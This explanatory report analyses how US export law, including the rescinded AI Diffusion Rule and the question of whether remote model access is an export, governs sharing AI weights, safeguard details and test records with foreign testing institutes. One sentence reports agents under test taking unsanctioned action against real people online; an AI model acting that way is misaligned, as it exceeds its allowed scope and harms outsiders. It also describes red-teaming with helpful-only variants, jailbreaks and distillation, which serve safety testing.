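# US Export Controls and the Sharing of AI Models and Test Data with Foreign Governments

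## What foreign testers ask for, and how US export law works

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technical information people may send abroad, and to whom. For most of their history they covered things like weapons, machine tools, chemicals and computers. In artificial intelligence, they first covered the chips used to train models and then, from January 2025, the models themselves.

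That second step matters to a small group of foreign government institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The strongest models are mostly American. The best documented of these institutes is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, which also houses the main export control agency. CAISI has since changed its name to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current role, and AISI was using the new name by October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Most accounts of joint testing predate the change and use the old name.

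An American developer that gives AISI something to test may be exporting it. Usually the developer needs no permission, but sometimes it needs a license first, depending largely on what it shares.

### What testers ask for

The most valuable thing a developer could give is the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. The weights also let a tester look inside the model instead of judging it by its answers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this "white-box" access and think it probably gives the most accurate picture of risk. Their paper, written for RUSI, a London defence think tank, with support from Google, is about private evaluators, not governments. The paper also says developers hesitate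 to give this access because weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

AISI seems to have done much of its work without model weights. The two fullest accounts of what it has received are Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Neither mentions weights, and both seem to describe systems that the companies kept and let others use. It is still possible that a developer has sent AISI weights.

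AISI has certainly had query access, meaning its staff can put prompts to a model and read the answers, often before the public can. AISI lists joint tests with its US counterpart on pre-release versions of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. It also lists work on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Hurel and colleagues put its total at 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

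Some of this access is to versions that nobody can buy. Testers learn little about how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them, so developers supply "helpful-only" variants, which largely comply with whatever a user asks. Anthropic provided models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that testers could build an attack on the easiest version and then refine it against the harder ones. OpenAI also supplied helpful-only variants, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. As a trusted partner, AISI can also turn off the filters that block hacking requests, a configuration that is not on sale. It had done so when, in July 2026, agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes in detail.

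Testers also want technical information about the model and its safeguards, and the British have received a lot of it. Anthropic gave its government testers the architecture of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its content policies, including the specific requests it prohibits. It also showed them the live scores that its classifiers (smaller models that watch for misuse) assigned to each attempt. OpenAI shared prototypes of its safeguards, internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* broadly confirms this, thanking both companies for non-public tooling and safeguard details. The access helped testers find flaws. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and one jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its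 safeguards instead of patching the individual vulnerability.

Finally, foreign testers ask for detailed test records: the prompts, the model's full answers, the scores, and logs of what an agent did at each step. A developer may send an institute its internal results, and an institute may send the developer records from its own tests. AISI's July 2026 exercise alone generated 122 runs across seven models. For most subjects, it doesn't matter who reads these records, but it does matter when a transcript shows an unprotected model explaining a step in making a pathogen.

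### The institutes and their network

AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new name came out of a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

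The network's members mostly share testing methods. Singapore's institute has written on how to test a whole AI system rather than just its model, and France's on what to prioritize when time and computing power are short. Canada's institute argues for openness about how evaluators work, but would withhold chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets and the details of jailbreaks. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes a similar distinction for the British and American institutes. She would have them share evaluation standards and software freely. By default, they would not give the network weights, access to unreleased models or pre-release results, though they might share these bilaterally with a trusted ally. Her reasons are the risks of leaks and of losing companies' trust, and export law plays little part in her reasoning.

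Members also differ in their legal power to obtain access. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can fine a provider that refuses. A US developer could in principle have a duty under EU law to hand something over and a duty under US law to get a license first.

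### How BIS decides whether a license is needed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern items with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress had let the previous statute lapse, and presidents had kept the EAR in force for years under emergency powers until the 2018 Act gave the regulations a permanent statutory basis. The Act also required the executive branch to look for "emerging and foundational technologies" that existing controls did not cover, and in November 2018 BIS named artificial intelligence as a candidate.

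If an engineer in San Francisco wants to email AISI a description of how a new model's safeguards work, does her employer need a license?

It depends first on whether the document is subject to the EAR at all. Nearly everything in the United States is, and so is American-origin material wherever in the world it sits. The main exceptions are published information, the results of fundamental research, and items that another agency controls. If the document is subject to the EAR, emailing it to London is plainly an export, since the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) takes in any transmission out of the country, in any manner. (The same definition reaches a "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A separate rule covers reexports from one foreign country to another.)

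The next step is to classify the item using BIS's Commerce Control List. *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, explains how the list works. It has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, including 0 (nuclear materials), 4 (computers) and 9 (propulsion and space vehicles). Each category has five groups: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that begins with its category number and group letter. For example, 4E091 falls under computers (4) and technology (E). It was the entry for closed model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026.

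"Technology" here means only information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to do certain related things such as repair it. The entries in group E generally cover technology for particular items on the list. A document about something that no entry covers is not on the list, even if it is secret. It is EAR99, the class for everything that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own. Most consumer goods are EAR99, and a description of an ordinary AI safeguard very likely is too.

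The destination matters mainly for listed items. Each entry gives its reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism, and BIS publishes a chart showing which reasons apply to each country. An exporter needs a license if one of the item's reasons is marked for the destination. BIS also sorts countries into groups, which determine who may use the license exceptions. Close allies, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, are in a favoured group called A:5. Singapore is in the next most favoured group, A:6, and Kenya is in neither. Ten institutes in one network can therefore face different rules for the same document. In April 2024, BIS dropped most of its list-based license requirements for Britain and Australia to support the AUKUS defence pact.

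Finally, the need for a license depends on the recipient and the purpose. Even an EAR99 item needs one if the exporter knows that it will go into a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or a missile program of concern, or if the recipient is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations it considers a risk. Neither condition fits a British government laboratory checking whether a model could help a terrorist.

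So the engineer can probably send her email. The same is true by default for most of what AISI receives, which is unlisted material going to a close ally for a defensive purpose. BIS can change this by adding an entry to the list. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement at once, without public rulemaking. The government can act quickly against one developer, as it did in June 2026, when an order restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic redeployed both from 1 July, after the government lifted the restriction, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported.

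### Licenses, delays and penalties

A developer that faces a license requirement first looks for a license exception, which allows exports without an individual license under certain conditions. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers many listed items going to A:5 countries, provided the recipient signs a statement accepting the terms. If no exception fits, the developer applies to BIS for a license, and BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

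BIS has nine days to refer an application to the other departments, which then have 30 days to answer. Applications are supposed to be resolved or sent to the President within 90 days, but the clock stops whenever BIS sends the applicant a question. In fiscal year 2023, applications took 38 days on average, and BIS denied about 2% of them. But in August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stalled and that the backlog was the longest in over thirty years.

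Pre-release testing moves faster than that. AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, with roughly weekly meetings, and OpenAI built new test configurations in response to the testers' latest findings. Applying for a new license for each configuration would be impractical, but it would also be unnecessary, because a BIS license normally lasts four years and can cover a described range of technology for a named recipient. The delay causes problems at the start of a relationship, or when a new rule or letter arrives partway through.

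Company lawyers are cautious even where the risk looks small because of the penalties. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties don't require intent. For each violation, BIS can impose a penalty of about $374,000 (as of 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and it can bar a company from exporting. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

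The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are a separate and stricter regime. The State Department runs them under the Arms Export Control Act. They cover items on the US Munitions List and related "technical data", roughly the information needed to design, build or operate those items. ITAR has no equivalent of EAR99. Exporting an item on the list generally requires a license or a specific exemption, even if the buyer is an ally. ITAR also restricts "defense services", which include helping a foreign person design or use a weapon, sometimes even when the help draws only on public information. Criminal penalties match those under the EAR, and civil ones start higher, at about $1.27 million per violation as of 2025. A 2008 presidential directive set a 60-day target for most State Department licenses.

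A commercial chatbot is not a munition, and ITAR does not cover a model just because it is powerful. ITAR could cover a version that a developer built for a weapons program, or a test record that contains real weapons data.

### Why unreleased models seldom count as published

Much AI research ends up online, so it may fall under the EAR's exclusion for published information. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and generally outside the regulations, once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on an open website is enough, so a company can put a research paper or a model's weights on the internet without asking whether sharing it with a reader in Beijing requires a license.

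An unreleased model fails that test almost by definition. The weights of a released but closed model also fail, because when OpenAI puts a model on sale, the public gets its answers but not its weights. A helpful-only variant is even further from passing, because its developer never plans to release it. A safeguard document that AISI receives in confidence fails too, because it comes with the kind of restriction that the rule excludes.

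The scores that a developer prints in a system card, the public document that accompanies a new model, are published, but the transcripts behind them are not unless someone releases those too. The Canadian institute's policy of selective disclosure has the awkward side effect of keeping the withheld details inside the EAR. The details that a responsible evaluator withholds on chemical, biological or cyber risks are also the ones most likely to matter to export control.

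Section 734.7 also covers an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm that someone sends to co-authors or reviewers with the intention of making it public if a journal or conference accepts it. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute could share drafts on that basis when they worked together on the data poisoning research that AISI announced in October 2025. This applies only to material meant for publication.

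The other exclusion, in section 734.8, is for fundamental research. It covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers ordinarily publish, as long as they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information. It no longer applies if the sponsor can veto the findings, because the researchers are then not free to publish.

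Much of AISI's published science might qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. But the exclusion covers what comes out of the research, and a note to section 734.8 says that it does not extend to controlled technology or software released so that the research can happen. If a developer needed a license to share a safeguard design with AISI, it would still need one even if AISI promised to publish a paper about the design. ITAR's version of the exclusion is narrower, since it protects research at accredited American universities, which leaves out both private AI developers and AISI.

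Most of what testers want is therefore subject to the EAR, and the need for a license turns on the narrower points below.

| What the tester asks for | The legal question it raises |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Does any entry on the control list cover them, now that BIS has rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule? |
| Query access to an unreleased model | If the model stays on a server in the United States, does the developer export anything when a foreign tester uses it? |
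| Technical information about the model and its safeguards | Is it "technology" for a listed item, or EAR99? |
| Detailed test records | Do the contents include controlled information, for instance on weapons, under the EAR or ITAR? |

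## Controls on model weights: the January 2025 rule and its rescission

BIS's control list no longer has an entry that names model weights, though it had one from January 2025 to November 2026. BIS never enforced that entry, but it is probably still the US government's most detailed statement on who abroad may hold a frontier model's weights.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the entry in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule is about chips. It required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world and added a similar requirement for the weights of the most advanced models.

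BIS singled out the weights because someone who steals them needs little else to reproduce the model. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS also worried that a thief could remove the safeguards, and that weights are easy to copy. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained them once could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that it would be hard to stop further copies from spreading. BIS thought some of this risk remained even with a vetted recipient in an allied country with good export controls, so it wanted a license requirement for every destination.

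BIS also reasoned that holding back the weights would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights spread around the world. Government testing institutes do this kind of work, but the rule had no exception specifically for them.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, controlled a model's "parameters", meaning any values it learns in training, if the training had used 10^26 or more computational operations. The count included operations used in later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare data. So the entry would also have covered a helpful-only variant that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model.

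BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's capability. It accepted that this was only a proxy and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The proxy is convenient, though, because developers set a computing budget before training and can therefore tell in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. BIS saw no point in controlling models below the threshold, since their weights were already on servers across the world and foreign developers had similar models.

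The entry did not cover "published" weights, as the EAR defines that term elsewhere. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with 10^26 operations. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now, partly because wide availability lets governments and independent researchers assess a model's dangers and work on defences. The same reasoning is a decent argument for giving closed weights to a government tester, but BIS did not apply it to that case.

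People who fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private could also stay outside the entry if they kept the additional training within a limit. In the preamble, BIS set that limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25, though the difference no longer matters in practice.

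A further exclusion could raise the 10^26-operation threshold. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to produce a model as capable as the best published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a developer could have exported, without a license, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. Developers could decide for themselves whether a model qualified, relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a ruling.

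As open models improved, older closed models would therefore have dropped off the control list. This would have been little help to foreign institutes doing pre-release testing, since they most want to see the newest models.

### Who could receive the weights

Section 742.6(a)(13) required a license to send covered weights to any country, including Britain, although BIS had dropped most of its other list-based requirements for Britain nine months earlier. The requirement applied to the weights, not to using a model through an app or a programming interface, and BIS said it was placing no new restrictions on such use.

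The preamble gives two incompatible accounts of how BIS would have decided on applications. BIS wrote on one page that it would apply a presumption of denial to every application involving these weights, and on the next that it would presume approval for a list of allied countries and denial for everywhere else. Law-firm summaries of the rule also differ on this point.

Section 742.6(b)(14) of the regulation, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets a presumption of denial only for end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the listed countries. The blanket presumption of denial in the preamble is therefore wrong. The section sets no standard for end users based inside the listed countries. Only the preamble provides a presumption of approval for them, but this still seems the best reading of what BIS intended.

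An applicant could try to overcome the presumption of denial by showing that the recipient was secure and unlikely to pass the weights on, but regulators would refuse the license by default.

Most recipients in the listed countries would never have needed to apply, because BIS also created a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. It let developers send weights without a license to entities based in 18 places outside the United States:

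- in Europe: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan

This is a much shorter list than A:5, the EAR's existing group of close allies. Poland, Austria and Switzerland are in A:5, for example, but not among the 18.

Eligibility for the exception depended more on where an organisation or its ultimate parent had its headquarters than on where it kept the weights. A British company could have received them at a data centre in Singapore or Nairobi, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in London could not have used the exception at all.

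According to the preamble, AIA was the only license exception for these weights. By that account, a developer could not have used the EAR's older exception for shipments to cooperating governments.

#### The security conditions

Under the exception, the recipient had to store the weights in a facility that met a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's security program for cloud services. An assessor accredited by that program had to certify compliance every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

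Other conditions required the recipient to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data and to run a program for detecting insider threats. The recipient also had to vet anyone with unescorted access, and to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. BIS gave recipients until January 15, 2026, to comply, eight months after the deadline for the rest of the rule.

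One condition could have hindered testing by requiring the recipient to limit how fast data could flow out through every interface to the weights. If an interface allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the recipient could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface, such as one for running or fine-tuning the model. Testers want weights mainly to look inside the model, which can mean reading out large amounts of internal data in ways that nobody specified beforehand. With careful engineering, a tester might have done this and still met the condition, but BIS seems to have written the condition with commercial data centres in mind.

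The rule required little paperwork for exporting model weights. For large chip orders, the exporter had to obtain a signed certification from the recipient and send it to BIS, but weights needed no such certification. A developer that was satisfied with the recipient's security could therefore have sent them without notifying the US government.

#### Foreign employees

Because ECCN 4E091 was a technology entry, letting a foreign engineer in the United States see the weights could have been a deemed export. Without an exemption, an American developer might have needed licenses to let many of its own staff see them.

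The rule avoided this by exempting from the license requirement deemed exports and deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in the United States or one of the 18 listed places. An Indian engineer at a San Francisco laboratory could keep working with the weights. A Kenyan citizen on AISI's permanent staff in London could too, if AISI counted as such an organisation. But the developer would have needed a license before letting a Kenyan government employee inspect the same weights in San Francisco.

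#### Foreign-made models

A new "foreign direct product" rule in section 734.9(l) also made a closed model trained abroad subject to the EAR if it was above the threshold and its developer had trained it on advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. BIS believed that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. The model would have remained subject to the EAR even if a developer trained it further on other hardware.

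A French company that trained such a model in France could therefore have needed a US license before sharing its weights with Singapore's institute. The license requirement also covered transfers within a single foreign country. A British company that wanted to give its weights to AISI in London would have had to rely on the same exception, and meet the same security conditions, as a company in California.

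### Five recipients, one set of weights

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and in early 2026 an American developer wanted outside help checking an unreleased model. The model is closed, was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and is stronger than any open model. The developer wants to send the weights to four national institutes and to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

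| Recipient | On the list? | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes | No license if its facility met the security conditions; otherwise a license, with approval presumed |
| Japan's institute | Yes | The same as for UK AISI |
| EU AI Office | Belgium is, the EU is not | Probably the same as for UK AISI, since the Commission has its headquarters in Brussels |
| Singapore's institute | No | A license, with denial presumed |
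| Kenya's institute | No | A license, with denial presumed |

The first three rows assume that a government body could use the exception, which isn't obvious. The exception's wording suits companies, since it refers to an "ultimate parent company", which a ministry does not have. When BIS explained its choice of countries, it also wrote about encouraging firms to use advanced AI.

But the operative word is "entities", and other parts of the same rule suggest that this includes governments. A passage on chip transfers in the copy from AGORA refers to a "government entity" of Macau. Another refers to military and intelligence entities "headquartered" in embargoed countries, so BIS applied that word to state bodies too. The best evidence is the next exception in the regulations, which covers chip manufacturing. BIS limited it to a "private sector end user" and expressly excluded anyone acting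 for a government other than that of the United States. BIS could have used similar language to exclude governments from AIA, but it did not.

So AISI and its Japanese counterpart could most likely have received the weights without a license. BIS never had to rule on the question, and a cautious developer would probably have asked it for an advisory opinion before sharing the weights.

The exception is harder to apply to the EU AI Office. Only 10 of the EU's 27 member states were on the list, and the EU itself was not. Read literally, the exception required only a headquarters in a listed country, and Brussels is in one. It would also have covered the Commission's offices in Luxembourg, which was not on the list, provided that the storage there was secure enough. The employee carve-out would have covered a Polish or Greek official on the permanent staff, but perhaps not an expert on loan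 from the Polish government, who could still count as Poland's employee. BIS might also have objected to giving the weights to an institution that answers partly to 17 governments it had left off the list.

Singapore and Kenya would have faced a presumption of denial despite belonging to the same international testing network as the other three. The Commerce Department had helped to bring that network together, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's speech at the network's first meeting among its public statements about the rule. The two institutes could still have tested the model remotely, but they would have needed BIS to make an exception to its policy to get the weights. A developer that wanted to treat all members alike would have had to keep the weights from everyone or apply for licenses that it expected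 BIS to refuse.

### How the rule ended

The license exceptions were available as soon as BIS published the rule, but exporters did not have to comply with the new restrictions until May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, so in practice exporters never had to comply. Kharon, a risk-intelligence firm, noted that three new guidance documents accompanied the announcement and seemed to focus more narrowly on China's access to advanced chips and the models they make possible.

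The new administration objected to the rule as a whole. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". BIS promised a much simpler rule that would ensure American dominance in AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry had protested, as had partner and allied governments. These complaints are about red tape and lost business, and they leave BIS's original argument about weights largely unanswered. An official could agree that the rule was too bureaucratic and still think that a leak of frontier weights would be disastrous.

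The announcement was a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule remained on the books. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies therefore had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

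In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on May 12, GAO agreed that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to report new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it meant to use its discretion, and that the press release merely began the process of rescission. GAO accepted the second point, but Commerce had not finished that process, so the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

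On that view, a developer that sent covered weights to Singapore without a license in the summer of 2026 would have broken the law. The officials then in charge would almost certainly not have penalized it, but a later administration might have. That risk gave companies a reason to hesitate before sharing weights with a foreign government, though there is no sign that any developer held back because of it.

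BIS formally ended the January 2025 rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Its text refers to "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, as a recent executive order requires. BIS's press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and does not mention model weights.

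The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it removed ECCN 4E091 and several license exceptions. BIS kept some of the chip provisions, including the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. It did not replace the control on model weights.

### What governs weights now

Closed weights are still subject to the EAR but no longer have their own control list entry. The weights of an ordinary commercial model are therefore probably EAR99, as they probably were before January 2025. BIS does not appear to have ruled on this, but a developer that wants certainty can request a formal classification.

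An unusual model might still fall under another entry. For example, ECCN 4A005 covers systems "specially designed" or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, a category of hacking tool, and related entries cover the associated software and technology. These entries might cover the weights of a model built specifically for that purpose, but probably not those of a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, since its developer did not design it for that.

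The controls on end uses and end users also remain. They cover exports for weapons programs and exports to parties on the Entity List, to Iran or North Korea, and to the military intelligence services of China and several other countries. A civilian institute that tests models for safety does not fall into any of these categories.

So the developer in the example could probably send its weights to all five recipients today without a license. Singapore's position has changed the most. The November rule removed the presumption of denial for weights, but it also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Singapore's institute can now receive a frontier model's weights more easily than the hardware to run them on, though it could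 use chips already in the country.

For most institutes, the main obstacle to getting weights is now probably the developer's fear of a leak, a concern Hurel and colleagues found among companies dealing with private evaluators. The rescission also removed the security conditions, so US law no longer requires an institute to keep a developer's weights in a windowless server room, though a sensible developer might well insist on something similar by contract.

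The law could change again quickly. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS add an entry to the control list without first asking for public comment, and the AI Diffusion Rule took effect four months before its comment period closed. BIS can also order a single developer to get a license without changing the list, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

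## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

When BIS issues an order to a single developer, it can generally restrict only exports, reexports and transfers. Foreign testers mostly send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so BIS's power over their work depends largely on whether this remote use counts as an export. If it does, BIS could require a license for it at any time, even though exporting an ordinary model to Britain probably doesn't require one today. Otherwise, BIS would have little power to stop a test run from London unless Congress changed the law.

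The Commerce Department acted as if it could treat remote use of a model as an export in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay about the order, calls the legal question unsettled but mostly sides against the department. Much of the essay's argument rests on positions that the department's own Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took on cloud computing years earlier.

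### The argument that it isn't an export

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To export a model, a developer must either send it out of the United States or release its technology or source code to a foreign person.
2. A release must actually reveal technology or source code.
3. Someone who queries a model sees its answers, but not its weights or source code.
4. So a developer that lets a foreigner query a model has not exported the model.

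The first premise comes from section 734.13, the EAR's definition of an export. When a tester in London queries a model in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia. Only its answer goes to London, and that answer might itself be an export.

BIS adopted the current definition of a release, found in section 734.15, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). For a release to occur, a foreign person has to inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receive either one in conversation or in writing. BIS explained that someone who looks briefly at a machine doesn't necessarily learn how to build it, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Some commenters asked for clearer wording that an inspection must actually reveal something, but BIS thought the text was already clear enough.

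BIS applied similar reasoning to passwords. Suppose an engineer stores controlled designs in a database and a foreign colleague later uses a password to copy them. The colleague, rather than the engineer who stored the designs, causes the release. But anyone who supplies a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release needs the same permission they would need to hand over the designs. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability that such a release will happen.

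A person who queries a model sees much less than the colleague with the password. The user sends a prompt and gets a reply but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, according to the Harvard Law Review.

#### BIS's position on cloud computing

BIS has also said several times that letting foreigners use a computer or program in the United States is not in itself an export. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

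BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to a foreign tester's case. A company asked whether foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without downloading them. Their governments were outside the group of countries that get favourable treatment for encryption. BIS answered that no license was necessary, because the users would send in data and get processed data back, and no software would leave the country. AISI is also a foreign government body using an American program it cannot download.

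In 2016 BIS wrote that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. One covers servicing an item involved in a violation. The other covers help with missiles or chemical or biological weapons, and it can apply even if nothing is exported. By contrast, Treasury's sanctions on Russia do restrict some cloud services. The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict remote use of models.

These opinions are good evidence of how BIS has interpreted its rules, but they don't settle whether using an AI model remotely counts as an export. Each applies only to the facts the company described, and none was about an AI model. The customers in the 2009 case ran programs of their own choosing on their own data, and the provider couldn't see what they were running. An AI developer also supplies the program, and the model's answers can contain information that the user never had. BIS also cautioned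 in 2014 that, although no software had been exported, "there may be export of technology".

Burns (2013), in a presentation to an association of research universities, mocked the earlier opinions because they cleared the cloud provider but did not address the cloud user. An AI developer that runs its model on rented servers is a cloud user, so it cannot rely on the argument that it merely supplies computing power. It needs the broader argument that a foreigner who uses a hosted program does not receive the program.

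### Whether distillation changes the answer

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce's argument to rely on "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. The new model has different weights but can acquire many of the original's abilities. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way. If querying a model can give a rival much of the benefit of stealing it, a control that covers only the weights has a serious gap.

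That is a good reason for Congress or BIS to consider new rules, but a weaker reason to think the existing rules already cover queries. The most direct reply is that a user who could distil a model but hasn't done so has only potential access to its abilities.

The essay's other reply compares models with ordinary software. Programmers usually convert the source code they write, which people can read, into object code, which a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source. Even so, section 734.13 expressly leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, so an American company can give a foreign engineer in San Francisco a compiled program without making a deemed export. By the same reasoning, remote use of a model probably shouldn't count as a release just because the user might be able to distill the model.

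The comparison helps show how BIS thinks about extraction, but it doesn't prove that remote access is exempt. The exclusion applies only to foreigners inside the United States, and emailing the same object code to London would be an ordinary export. BIS also wrote an explicit exclusion for object code and has not written one for access to models.

The distillation argument is stronger against someone who is actually distilling a model. BIS could argue that several million answers together reveal information necessary to develop a competing model. That argument would support controls on mass extraction, but it would be hard to extend to an institute that asks questions to measure a model's dangers. An institute could also agree not to train models on the answers, and a developer could cap the number of queries.

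### Whether an answer can itself be controlled

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises the separate possibility that a model's answers are exports. The EAR's definition of technology does not require a human author, so a model's explanation of how to develop a controlled hacking tool is arguably technology. When that explanation goes from a server in Virginia to a laptop in London, the developer may have exported technology, even though the model never moved.

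This argument avoids the difficulty about release because the user sees the answer. It also fits the caveat in BIS's 2014 opinion. Within its limits, the argument is probably right. An engineer who emailed the same instructions to London could need a license, and there is no obvious reason to treat the instructions differently because a model wrote them.

But it covers only particular answers. Most answers have nothing to do with an item on the control list, and many others repeat published information, which is outside the EAR. (A model that combines published facts into a new procedure is a harder case, because the procedure itself may be unpublished.) Harvard Law Review also notes that the June order named the two models but did not identify any outputs or any controlled items they might help to develop. Users have, at most, potential access to answers that a model has not yet written.

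Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign access needs the further justification that the developer's filters cannot be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted. Much of the legal dispute is therefore a factual one about how well the safeguards work, which is one of the things foreign institutes test.

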